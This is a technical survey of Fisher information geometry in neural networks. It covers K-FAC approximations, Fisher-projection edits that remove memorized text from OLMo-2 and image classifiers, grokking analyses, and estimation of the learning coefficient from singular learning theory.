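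K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, keeps more of the structure within each layer. For a single example, the gradient of log p_w for a layer's weight matrix is the product of the layer's input h and a backward signal s, the gradient at the layer's output before the nonlinear function. The layer's exact block of the Fisher matrix is the average of the product of hhᵀ and ssᵀ, which K-FAC approximates by averaging hhᵀ and ssᵀ separately and multiplying the results. For the 524,288 weights of Gogulapati's second hidden layer, this replaces about 275 billion entries with 1.3 million.

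K-FAC averages h² and s² separately, so it ignores any dependence between the input h and the backward signal s. Suppose that a weight has h² = 2 and s² = 0 for half the examples, and h² = 0 and s² = 2 for the other half. The weight never affects the predictions to first order, so its true Fisher entry is 0, but K-FAC multiplies two averages of 1 and gives 1.

The usual version of K-FAC also omits the interactions between layers. In the two-weight network, each layer has one weight, so K-FAC gives the same answer as the diagonal approximation. The same error occurs in every ReLU network, because rescaling a neuron changes the weights of two adjacent layers together. A layer-by-layer approximation assigns a positive length to this change if the neuron has a first-order effect on the output.

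The empirical Fisher matrix replaces outputs drawn from the model with the actual labels. Ky cites Künstner and colleagues (2019) for the warning that the two matrices are not generally interchangeable. Suppose every input to the two-weight network at (1, 1) is 1 or −1. If the labels are y = x, all the errors are zero, so the entire empirical Fisher matrix is zero, even though the predictions are still sensitive to the weights. If the labels are y = 3x, every entry is four times its value in the Fisher matrix. The name can be confusing because Karakida and colleagues use "empirical" for a matrix that averages over a finite set of inputs but does not use the labels.

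Methods that need the inverse of the Fisher matrix usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix, called damping. Karakida and colleagues note that the amount of damping is crucial in practice. Damping also brings back part of the original problem, because two steps that change the function equally can again have different lengths. For example, the step (0.1, −0.1) at (1, 1) and the matching step (1, −0.01) at (10, 0.1) produce the same change in the function. With damping of 0.01, the first has a squared length of 0.0002 and the second has a squared length of 0.01, which is fifty times as large.

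## Separating memorized from general structure with the Fisher matrix

Most directions in parameter space have small Fisher eigenvalues, which means that moving along them hardly changes a network's predictions on average. Some of these directions may still matter a great deal for a few training examples, so researchers have looked for memorization there. Deleting them removes much memorized material from image classifiers and language models, but it can also damage arithmetic and factual recall. How well this works depends on the layer and on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix.

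### Why memorized directions should have small eigenvalues

The Fisher matrix for a dataset is the average of the matrices for its N examples,

F = (1/N) Σ F_x,

where F_x measures how sensitive the prediction for example x is to each parameter change. Take 50,000 training images. A direction that helps the network detect edges might have a sensitivity of 1 for every image, so its average is also 1. Another direction might affect only one mislabeled image, with a sensitivity of 1,000, which gives it an average of 0.02. For that image, the second direction is a thousand times as sharp as the first, but over the whole dataset it is fifty times as flat.

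Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorized example tends to be sharply curved. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argue that the sharp directions differ from one memorized example to the next, so averaging the curvature over examples flattens them. Features that many examples share use the same directions, so those directions keep their large eigenvalues.

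The argument holds only if memorized examples rely on mostly separate directions. If 5,000 mislabeled images all relied on the second direction, its average sensitivity would be 100 and it would rank above the edge detector.

### Fisher projection

The test works as follows:

1. Train a network on data that include some examples it can fit only by memorizing them, such as images with random labels.
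2. Compute the Fisher matrix of one layer and sort its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
3. Replace the layer's weights w with their projection onto the top k eigenvectors, Σ (uᵢᵀw)uᵢ for i from 1 to k.
4. Measure accuracy separately on new examples, ordinary training examples and memorized ones, and repeat for other values of k.

If the hypothesis is right, accuracy on ordinary examples should recover at a smaller k than accuracy on memorized ones. In the 50,000-image example, if the weights have a component of 0.5 along the memorizing direction, deleting it changes the predictions by an average divergence of about ½ × 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.0025, and all of that change comes from the one mislabeled image.

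Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that this procedure can take the theory beyond the small parameter changes the Fisher matrix describes, because deleting many directions can move the weights a long way.

The order of the eigenvectors also depends on how the neurons are scaled. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons with one incoming weight each, the neurons never respond to the same input, and the Fisher entries of the two weights are 1 and 0.5. Projecting onto the top eigenvector keeps the first neuron's weight and deletes the second's. If the first neuron's incoming weight is multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, the network computes the same function, but the Fisher entry of the incoming weight falls from 1 to 0.01. Projecting onto the top eigenvector then deletes the first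 neuron's weight instead. Results from Fisher projection therefore apply to networks at the scales that ordinary training gives them.

### Removing memorized text from a language model

Merullo and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire edited OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They collected passages that the models had memorized, counting a passage as memorized if a model, given 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), produced the next 48 exactly. They also collected famous quotations whose last eight tokens the model could complete.

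They used the K-FAC approximation, which uses separate matrices for a layer's inputs and backward signals. Pairing an eigenvector of one matrix with an eigenvector of the other gives a direction in the weights, and the product of the two eigenvalues estimates the curvature in that direction. They kept the pairs with the largest products until those products reached a chosen share of the total. For example, if the input eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the backward eigenvalues are 3 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. Reaching 60% of the total requires only the first pair, and reaching 75% requires the first two.

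For the model with 7 billion parameters, they edited only the fully connected parts of three of the later layers, using a share of 60%. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off. The table gives the percentage of passages reproduced exactly or questions answered correctly.

| Task | Original model | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
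|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Memorized quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

BalancedSubnet trained on half of the training passages and did well on the other half, but it left most of the quotations intact. The K-FAC edit removed far more of them without training on any list of memorized text, though Merullo and colleagues did use some memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

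The edit did not remove all the memorized text. When the researchers varied the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced verbatim rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They do not claim that the removal is permanent, and expect that further training could bring some of the text back.

The edit's side effects suggest that small eigenvalues are not specific to memorization. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell by as much as 78% for rare kinds of fact, such as who runs a company, but barely changed for common kinds, such as a country's largest city.

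One explanation is that the model memorizes arithmetic problems and answers. Another, which Merullo and colleagues leave open, is that it has a precise general method for arithmetic that most text never uses. Both would produce small eigenvalues, because the Fisher matrix came from about 20 million tokens of general training text. Recomputing the matrix on text with much more arithmetic would help distinguish the two explanations, although frequently repeated answers could also gain larger eigenvalues.

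A simpler edit did almost as well on this model. It deletes the directions with the smallest singular values, which requires only the weights, not a measurement of curvature. After this edit, the model reproduced 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, was 22.5, compared with 22.8 after the K-FAC edit and 19.0 for the original model. Curvature helped more in the version with 1 billion parameters, which still reproduced 27.7% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the simpler one.

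Curvature also helped in a vision transformer that Merullo and colleagues trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. Both edits cut the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The K-FAC edit, which uses curvature, restored the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The simpler edit restored the correct label for 58.9% and raised accuracy on new images to 67.8%.

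The separation in these vision transformers also depended on weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training. Stronger weight decay usually separated memorized from ordinary images more sharply, with a large jump at around 0.3, the standard setting for this architecture. A network's Fisher geometry therefore reflects its training settings as well as what it memorized.

### Exact Fisher matrices in a small image classifier

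Bernstein and colleagues used a network small enough that they could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix instead of the K-FAC approximation. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 until it fit every training example, including some it could only memorize. In one experiment, these were 500 images of random noise with random labels, about 1% of the training set. In the other, the researchers gave 10% of the ordinary pictures wrong labels.

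| Memorized examples | Part of the network | Data for the Fisher matrix | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images | First layer | All training images | Clear |
| Noise images | Last layer | All training images | None |
| Wrong labels | First layer | Clean images, or a sample of all | Partial in both cases |
| Wrong labels | Third-to-last layer | Clean images | Clear |
| Wrong labels | Third-to-last layer | Sample of all training images | Weaker |
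| Wrong labels | All layers together | Clean images | Clear |
| Wrong labels | All layers together | Sample of all training images | Breaks down |

With noise images, projecting the first layer onto about 45 eigenvectors gave nearly the highest accuracy on ordinary training and test images. Accuracy on the noise images was under 30%. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so some of the memorized information probably remained. In the last layer, accuracy on all three sets rose together as k increased. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the network's representations of noise and ordinary images have merged by that point, so editing the last layer can't separate them.

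In the wrong-label experiment, accuracy on the correct labels of the mislabeled images rose well above chance after projection, so the network had kept some general information about images that it had learned to misclassify.

### Does the matrix detect memorization or unusual inputs?

Unlike the other images, the noise images look nothing like photographs, and the network had to memorize them. Either difference could explain the clear separation in the first layer. Photographs made up 99% of the data for the Fisher matrix, so its top eigenvectors would favor features of photographs even if the noise images had followed a rule that the network could learn. Adding noise images whose labels depend on their average color, for example, would help tell the two explanations apart.

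Two further measurements by Bernstein and colleagues bear on this question. First, they calculated how much each example contributes to each eigenvector. The contribution of example i to eigenvector u is c_i = uᵀF_i u, and the participation ratio is

(Σ c_i)² / (n Σ c_i²),

where n is the number of examples. If 1,000 examples contribute equally, the ratio is 1, and if only one contributes, it is 0.001. With noise images, the first layer's ratio fell by about a factor of ten from the top eigenvectors to the bottom ones. Photographs dominated the top and noise images the bottom, as the hypothesis predicts.

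With wrong labels, where all the inputs are photographs, correctly and incorrectly labeled images contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum, whereas the hypothesis predicts that the mislabeled images' share grows toward the bottom. Projection still partly separated the two groups in this layer, so the averaging argument does not fully explain why projection worked.

Second, they deleted the top eigenvectors of a single example's own Fisher matrix. Removing nine of them for one noise image lowered accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The noise images therefore share important directions, even though their labels are unrelated. This conflicts with the idea that each memorized example has its own directions, and suggests that part of the network handles noise-like inputs in general. Mislabeled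 photographs fit the idea better, since removing nine directions for one of them left accuracy on the others' assigned labels at 99.8%.

### Choosing the examples for the Fisher matrix

The choice of data used to compute the Fisher matrix confounds these experiments, because it changes which directions count as important without changing the network. In the experiments with wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues separated memorized from general structure much more clearly when they computed the matrix only on correctly labeled images.

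Some of this improvement follows directly from leaving the mislabeled images out of the matrix. A direction that matters only to those images then has an eigenvalue of zero, so projection deletes it first. But accuracy also remained high on test images, which were not used to compute the matrix, so the result is not just an effect of testing on the images that were.

The Fisher matrix does not use the training labels, so the wrong labels affect it only through what the network has learned. One possible reason that 10% of the images can change the top eigenvectors so much is that confident predictions contribute little. In a two-class problem, an example's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. If the network is 99% sure of the correctly labeled images and 90% sure of the mislabeled ones,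 the mislabeled 10% contribute about as much as the other 90%, assuming equal gradients.

In practice, people rarely know which labels are wrong. Anyone who did could remove those examples and retrain, which would avoid the damage projection can do to other abilities. The clean-data results are therefore better evidence about where the network stores information than about how to repair a network with unknown errors. A small set of hand-checked examples might be enough to compute a useful Fisher matrix, but these experiments did not test how many it would take.

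### Recovering a general method in a small transformer

Bernstein and colleagues also tested memorization of whole tasks. They gave a three-block transformer pairs (x, y), with y = wᵀx for a hidden vector w, and trained it to predict the last y. A general solution estimates w from the earlier pairs. But if the transformer is trained on only a few vectors w, it can memorize them instead. Its performance on new vectors improved at first, then got worse as it overfit the training tasks.

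Each of the three blocks has an attention layer and a fully connected part (MLP). Projecting the second block's MLP onto its top Fisher eigenvectors improved performance on new tasks but hurt it on memorized ones. The projection closed about half the gap between the final model and the best one from earlier in training. Part of the general method therefore remained in the final model despite the memorization.

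Projecting any other part of the transformer made performance worse on both kinds of task. To find the one useful part and a good value of k, a researcher needs some new tasks to test on. The researcher could also use those tasks to stop training at the best moment, which would close the whole gap, so the experiment is more useful for locating memorization than for improving the model.

### Why projection can delete useful features

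A linear model by Bernstein and colleagues shows how removing memorized noise can help or hurt. Each training example has r informative features, which determine its correct label, and d barcode features, which are random numbers with variance 1. The barcode features are unrelated to the correct label but help identify the example, so the model can use them to fit corrupted labels.

After fitting the model to n examples by least squares, deleting the barcode coefficients lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

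S · d / (n − r − d − 1),

where S is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcode features, the reduction is about 0.11 times S. With 900 barcode features, it is about 10 times S, because the model has nearly enough freedom to fit all the noise.

This formula applies when the barcode features are already known. Fisher projection has to identify them from the eigenvalues, which in a linear model measure how much the features vary. An informative feature can be distinguished from the barcodes only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or about 1.32 in the first example. Below that threshold, the eigenvectors mix the informative feature with the barcodes, so removing the directions with small eigenvalues also removes part of that feature. Keeping every direction works best when few labels are wrong, while keeping an intermediate number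 works best when many are.

The same trade-off could explain the loss of arithmetic in OLMo-2, since a useful feature that varies little across general text would also have a small eigenvalue. The linear model makes this explanation plausible, but nobody has yet identified the arithmetic features in the deleted directions.

### Fisher geometry and grokking

Grokking occurs when a network starts to generalize long after fitting its training data. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grok with networks that learn steadily. They switched between the two by scaling the starting weights, since large starting weights favor early overfitting.

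One task was to add two numbers modulo 113. The other was to classify grids of up and down spins from the Ising model, a physics model of magnets, as being in an ordered or a disordered phase. Grokked and steadily trained networks learned the same main features. For addition, these were waves of particular frequencies. For the grids, the main feature was the energy, which depends on how many neighboring spins disagree.

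To study the paths that training took, they measured the angle between successive steps s and s′ with the Fisher metric:

cosine similarity = sᵀFs′ / (|s| |s′|),

where |s| is the Fisher length of s. A value of 1 means that the steps point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. They used a diagonal approximation of F.

Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that grokking follows a nearly straight path in both tasks. The evidence is clear for the Ising task, where the similarity peaked close to 1, but weaker for addition. Early in the Ising runs that grokked, the steps pointed almost directly toward the origin of parameter space, as they would if weight decay were shrinking all the weights together. These networks showed no sign of learning the energy better until they began to generalize. In the addition task, the steps pointed less directly toward the origin, and the wave features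 improved during the long period before generalization.

This difference may come from the training settings rather than the tasks. Weight decay was 0.1 for the Ising task and 0.00003 for addition, so it had far more influence on the Ising task. Each step also covered 200 epochs for the Ising task but only one for addition. Longer steps average out random movements, which tends to make a path look straighter.

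The finding also depends little on the Fisher metric. If all the weights shrink by the same factor, successive steps are parallel and their similarity is 1 under any fixed metric. Manning-Coe and colleagues repeated their measurements with Euclidean distance and saw similar behavior, though the patterns were more pronounced with the Fisher metric.

They also tried to compress the networks by deleting the weights with the smallest diagonal Fisher entries. Grokked networks had no consistent advantage, and the method worked worse than deleting the smallest weights, which they found puzzling. One possible reason is that a Fisher entry doesn't account for the size of the weight. Deleting a weight w with Fisher entry f changes the predictions by about ½fw². This is 0.5 for a weight of 10 with an entry of 0.01, but only 0.005 for a weight of 0.1 with an entry of 1. Ranking by Fisher entry alone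 would delete the weight of 10 first, even though deleting it changes the predictions more.

### Overfitting and the histogram of weights

Thiruthummal, Kim and Shelyag (2024), in *Information Geometry of Evolution of Neural Network Parameters While Training*, used Fisher information in a different way. They made a histogram of a network's weight values at each training step and measured how fast the histogram changed. If p(x, t) is the share of weights near the value x at time t, expressed as a density, their information velocity is

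Γ(t) = 2 √(∫ (∂√p(x, t)/∂t)² dx).

Adding up the velocity over time gives the information length, which measures how far the distribution of weights has moved. Thiruthummal and colleagues report that this movement changes character at about the time the network begins to overfit, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They claim that in some cases the change can predict overfitting without any test data. They also compare it to a phase transition in physics and give preliminary results on how it depends on the size of the system.

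The histogram contains no information about the positions of the weights, so shuffling a weight matrix could ruin the network's predictions, but the information length of that change would be zero. Conversely, rescaling ReLU neurons changes the histogram but not the predictions. The method therefore lacks the main advantage of the Fisher metric on predictions.

The information length may also measure little more than the variance of the weights. If the weights always follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and its standard deviation grows steadily from σ₁ to σ₂, the information length is √2 · log(σ₂/σ₁). Doubling the standard deviation therefore gives a length of about 0.98, whatever the network has learned. Real weights are not exactly normally distributed, so their histogram can contain more information than the variance, but variance is the natural baseline, as it was for neural persistence.

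The velocity is also noisy, and the researchers chose how much to smooth it by inspecting the plots for features of interest, which makes it harder to tell how sharp the transition is. The timing of the transition may not be directly due to overfitting. As a network comes close to fitting its training data, the gradients usually shrink and the weights move more slowly. Overfitting often begins during the same period, so even the average size of a training step might change around then.

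## Where the Fisher metric degenerates, and the learning coefficient

If the Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, a small step along the corresponding eigenvector has no first-order effect on the predictions. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes what happens beyond first order with a number called the learning coefficient. The coefficient has an exact definition and stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. But for real networks, researchers have to estimate it by random sampling, and the estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings.

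### What a zero eigenvalue leaves open

Consider a network with one weight w that outputs w²x, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and inputs whose mean square is 1. If the correct output is zero, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the model is K(w) = ½w⁴. The Fisher information is 4w², which is zero at the solution w = 0. K still rises on both sides of the solution, but more slowly than a quadratic would.

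The Fisher matrix of the two-weight network y = abx with true product 1 also has a zero eigenvalue at (a, b) = (1, 1), but there the weights can move along the curve ab = 1 without increasing K.

To distinguish the two cases, one has to look at the whole region around the solution, because K can rise at the same rate along a straight line in both. The line (1 + t, 1 − t) leaves the curve and changes the product to 1 − t², so K rises as ½t⁴, exactly as in the first network.

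### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near a solution w* whose expected loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), called local because V covers only the neighborhood of one solution. The multiplicity m is a whole number, and c is a constant. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many nearby settings are almost equally good.

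The table gives λ for the two networks and for an ordinary regression with two uncorrelated inputs. The last column shows how many times smaller the region becomes when ε falls by a factor of 10,000, from 0.005 to 0.0000005.

| Model | Region where K ≤ ε | λ | m | Shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = ax₁ + bx₂ | A disc of area 2πε | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| y = abx, true product 1 | A strip along ab = 1 with width proportional to √ε | 1/2 | 1 | 100 |
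| y = abx, true product 0 | A cross along both axes | 1/2 | 2 | 42 |
| y = w²x, true value 0 | An interval of length 2(2ε)^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 10 |

In the third row, which contains the extra logarithm, K = ½a²b², so the region is the set where |ab| ≤ s, with s = √(2ε). If both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is 4s(1 + log(1/s)). The logarithm comes from the origin, where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross and the region is wider than a simple strip.

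A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. The number of nonzero Fisher eigenvalues equals 2λ at some points but not at others. For y = abx, the Fisher matrix at (1, 1) has one nonzero eigenvalue, and λ = 1/2. At the origin, when the true product ab is 0, both eigenvalues are zero but λ is still 1/2.

The learning coefficient also avoids the rescaling objection to flatness. The strip around ab = 1 is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but its width is proportional to √ε at both points. Rescaling therefore changes the constant c but not λ. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) emphasize this advantage over Hessian-based measures in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

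Only some symmetries lower λ. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, explain that a finite symmetry, such as reordering neurons, creates separate copies of a solution but no flat directions, so λ does not change. Continuous symmetries do create flat directions. Attention scores depend on two d-by-k weight matrices only through their product. If the true product has the full rank k, and the data reveal every change in it, then

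λ = (2dk − k²)/2.

The second row of the table is the case d = k = 1. With d = 512 and k = 64, the two matrices have 65,536 weights and λ is 30,720, compared with 32,768 for a regular model with the same number of weights. If the true product has a lower rank, as in the third row, first-order counting no longer determines λ.

### The free-energy formula

Bayesian learning keeps every parameter setting and weights it by exp(−nLₙ(w)) times a prior, where Lₙ is the average loss on n training examples. The free energy Fₙ of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight, so regions with low free energy dominate the posterior distribution. Watanabe's formula for the region around w* is

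Fₙ = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The second term follows from the volume law. Most of the weight comes from parameter settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is roughly n^(−λ).

Suppose two solutions have the same training loss, one with λ = 10 and the other with λ = 15. With n = 50,000, the formula favors the first by a factor of about n⁵, or 3 × 10²³, ignoring constants. If the second solution's average loss is instead lower by 0.001, the first dominates only up to about 54,500 examples, and the second dominates beyond that. Such a sudden switch is known in singular learning theory as a Bayesian phase transition.

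Watanabe also proved that the expected generalization error is about λ/n when the model can represent the true distribution. This result concerns predictions averaged over the posterior, so it does not apply directly to a single trained network.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume of a region with a million dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from how much the loss rises, on average, when a random process wanders around a trained network ŵ:

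1. Record the loss Lₙ(ŵ).
2. Starting at ŵ, repeat the noisy gradient step w ← w − η[nβ∇Lₙ(w) + γ(w − ŵ)] + √(2η)·ξ, where ξ is a fresh vector of standard normal numbers. In practice, a random batch of examples supplies the gradient.
3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the others.
4. Report λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − Lₙ(ŵ)).

The inverse temperature is nβ, and raising it keeps the process closer to parameters with low loss. The γ term pulls the process back toward ŵ. Without this term, and in the limit of small steps, the average of nβK is exactly 1/2 for K = ½w² and 1/4 for K = ½w⁴, which are the correct values of λ.

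Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30, γ = 5 and a step size η of 0.0001. They ran the sampler three times independently, discarding 100 steps and recording 600 in each run. Varying only γ and the step size for a single trained model changed the estimates by orders of magnitude. The sampler barely moves if the step size is too small, which gives an estimate near zero, and the samples spread out too far if it is too large.

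A quadratic loss shows why the tether has such a large effect. A direction with curvature h should add 1/2 to λ, but with a tether it adds only

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, a direction with curvature 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the estimate. The estimate therefore mostly reflects directions whose curvature is well above γ/(nβ), which is 1/6 here. Rescaling a network can move directions across that threshold, so the estimate loses the invariance that makes λ attractive.

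Multiplicity causes another error in the estimate. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates this error for K = u²v², which has the same crossing as the third row of the table. At an inverse temperature of 10,000, the expected estimate is about 0.43 instead of 0.5. The gap shrinks only logarithmically as the inverse temperature rises, so by Cai's formula, getting within 0.01 of the correct value would take an inverse temperature of about 10⁴¹.

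### Following the coefficient through training

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC at successive checkpoints of small language models in *Loss landscape degeneracy and stagewise development in transformers*. Cullen and colleagues report that changes in the LLC curve corresponded to new linguistic abilities, and that Hoogland and colleagues also used the curves to study when certain circuits begin to form. The idea is that a network develops in stages, each with its own kind of degeneracy. λ is defined at a minimum, and a mid-training checkpoint may not be one, so an important question is how reliable these curves are.

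Cai tested this on MNIST with five three-layer networks. He compared five ways of estimating λ from the same sampled losses. Three subtract a reference loss, as in step 4, but choose different references. The other two use the variance of the loss, which needs no reference. Under the theory's assumptions, (nβ)² times that variance also approaches λ.

| Epoch | Reference: checkpoint | Reference: lowest sampled loss | Reference: final checkpoint's lowest sampled loss | Variance, raw | Variance, corrected |
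|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

A learning coefficient cannot be negative. The estimate of −3,161 arises because the network is not yet at a minimum after one epoch, so the sampler moves to parameters with lower loss than its starting point. Between epochs 40 and 100, the estimate rises when the checkpoint is the reference and falls when either of the others is, so a researcher could infer opposite trends from the same networks.

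Evaluating the loss on random batches adds noise, which inflates the variance. In one of Cai's toy models, batch noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, averaged over 64 batches, adds 6.25 to an estimate that should be about 0.55. His correction evaluates the loss on several batches at the same parameters, uses the spread to estimate the noise's contribution, and subtracts it. This reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58.

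On MNIST, batch noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. With the noise removed, the variance fell and then rose, while the raw variance kept falling. This pattern appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and tether strength. But the size of the rise depended on the tether, and the pattern disappeared when Cai removed the linear effect of the slope. He therefore treats the result as a measurement at a chosen scale and does not identify it with λ. A claimed stage in an LLC curve needs the same kind of check, with more than one reference and tether.

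### Grokking as a move between solutions

Cullen and colleagues use the learning coefficient λ to explain grokking. A memorizing solution and a generalizing solution can both fit the training data. If the generalizing solution has a lower λ, Bayesian theory assigns it a higher posterior probability. In their account, training reaches the memorizing solution first and moves to the generalizing one later.

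Their network added two numbers modulo 53. It had 162,816 weights, no biases, and 1,024 hidden neurons that squared their inputs. They trained it on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs with a learning rate of 0.0001, and averaged the results over 100 seeds. The LLC estimates used only the training pairs.

Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy increased. The pattern held for other moduli, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. This is the main evidence for the account. It shows that a measurement on training data can change at about the time a network starts to generalize.

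The trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure of curvature, followed nearly the same curve as the LLC until the end of the transition, then rose while the LLC kept falling. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as the network becoming simpler overall but sharper in the remaining directions.

The sampler may explain both why λ̂ tracks the trace at first and why the two later differ. With the settings used, the quadratic calculation above gives a λ̂ about three times the trace when every curvature is well below 1/6. Once some curvatures exceed 1/6, the trace can keep growing while each one's contribution to λ̂ levels off at 1/2. Repeating the estimates with a much weaker tether would test whether the LLC adds information that the trace lacks.

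Higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalization and lowered the peak LLC. Cullen and colleagues suggest that high learning rates steer training away from solutions with high λ, though they present this as an interpretation, not a derived result. The learning rate could equally well affect the delay and the peak separately, just as it could separately affect trajectory dimension and the generalization gap.

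Their formulas do not show that the generalizing solution has the lower λ. For a modulus p and K hidden neurons, the memorizing solution has λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, and the generic generalizing solution has λ = ½K(3p − 1). In the main experiment, λ is between 2,782.5 and 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one, so the generalizing solution has the higher value. The memorizing calculation holds the incoming weights fixed at random values and counts only the outgoing weights, while the generalizing calculation counts both.

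Cullen and colleagues call the second value a generic reference and note that λ is lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct neurons. For λ to fall below 27,136, the network would have to use at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons. They do not report how many it uses.

The value of 80,896 is also too large for the training loss. The formula gives half the number of independent ways the network's outputs can change. With about 1,124 training pairs and 53 outputs for each, that number is at most about 60,000, so the formula can give at most about 30,000.

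The final LLC estimates grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. But the number of weights, 3pK, also grows linearly with both, so the estimated curves are better evidence for the account than the formulas are.

### Dead directions

In a preprint, Shirodkar proposes a way to measure degeneracy without sampling. He calls a unit vector u a dead direction at a solution w* if uᵀF(w* + tu)u goes to zero as t does. His main theorem is that, under certain conditions, if K grows in proportion to t^(2k) along the line w* + tu, then uᵀFu is proportional to t^(2(k−1)).

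The two exponents are related because the predictions change in proportion to t^k. Divergence is quadratic in that change, so it scales as t^(2k). Fisher information is the square of the rate of change, so it scales as t^(2(k−1)). The slope α of log uᵀFu against log t therefore gives k = 1 + α/2. A single dead direction that meets the conditions contributes 1/(2k) to λ.

This works for y = w²x. The Fisher information 4w² is 0.04 at w = 0.1 and 0.0004 at w = 0.01, so it falls by a factor of 100 when w falls by a factor of 10. The slope is 2, which gives k = 2 and λ = 1/4, as in the table. Shirodkar also tested a linear network with layers of 6, 8 and 4 units. Over five seeds, the measured slope was 1.96 ± 0.07 and the estimate of λ was 0.253 ± 0.004; the correct value is 0.25.

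The same reading can fail for y = abx at (1, 1). The slope along the direction (1, −1) is again 2, which would suggest a contribution of 1/4, but the true contribution is zero because the weights can follow the curve ab = 1. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that no nondegenerate direction produce the same leading change in the predictions. Here, steps along the degenerate and nondegenerate directions both change the predictions through the product ab.

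A reading that satisfies every condition can still miss part of λ. Shirodkar gives the example K = ½(u²a² + u⁶). Along the line a = 0, K is ½u⁶, so k = 3 and the reading is 1/6. The full λ is 1/2 with multiplicity 2, because at any other value of a, K rises quadratically in u. The method recovers the coefficient of a slice through the solution. This equals the full coefficient only if the order of degeneracy stays the same along the set of solutions and the coordinates separate.

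Applying the method to trained networks requires more:

- The researcher needs a known solution and a known direction, and has to set t by hand. On actual training trajectories of linear networks, the slopes did not match the predicted whole numbers, and a spurious group appeared near 1.4. The count of degenerate directions was still informative.
- The layer-by-layer version for deep networks requires alignment, meaning that the dead direction corresponds to the same coordinate in every layer.
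- The predictions for training trajectories require an optimizer whose steps respect the network's continuous symmetries. Adam does not qualify, because it scales each weight's step separately. Shirodkar constructs a modified version that does.

Researchers often compute the empirical Fisher matrix instead, but all its eigenvalues fall as the network fits its data, and the plot can show a straight line with the wrong slope. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the exponent is right. For now, the proposal is most useful for checking models whose singularities mathematicians already understand.

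### Do Bayesian results apply to gradient descent?

The free-energy formula describes a posterior distribution, whereas training produces one network. For example, if the model is y = abx and the true product ab is 1, the posterior spreads along the curve ab = 1. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting weights determine the single point on the curve where it stops. A larger volume of low-loss parameters around a point does not by itself make training move there.

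Defenders of the theory reply that stochastic gradient descent is itself noisy. Cullen and colleagues cite work by Mandt and colleagues showing that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm approximately samples from a posterior at a temperature that depends on the learning rate and batch size. The assumptions include a small learning rate, batches much smaller than the dataset, and noise of equal strength in every direction.

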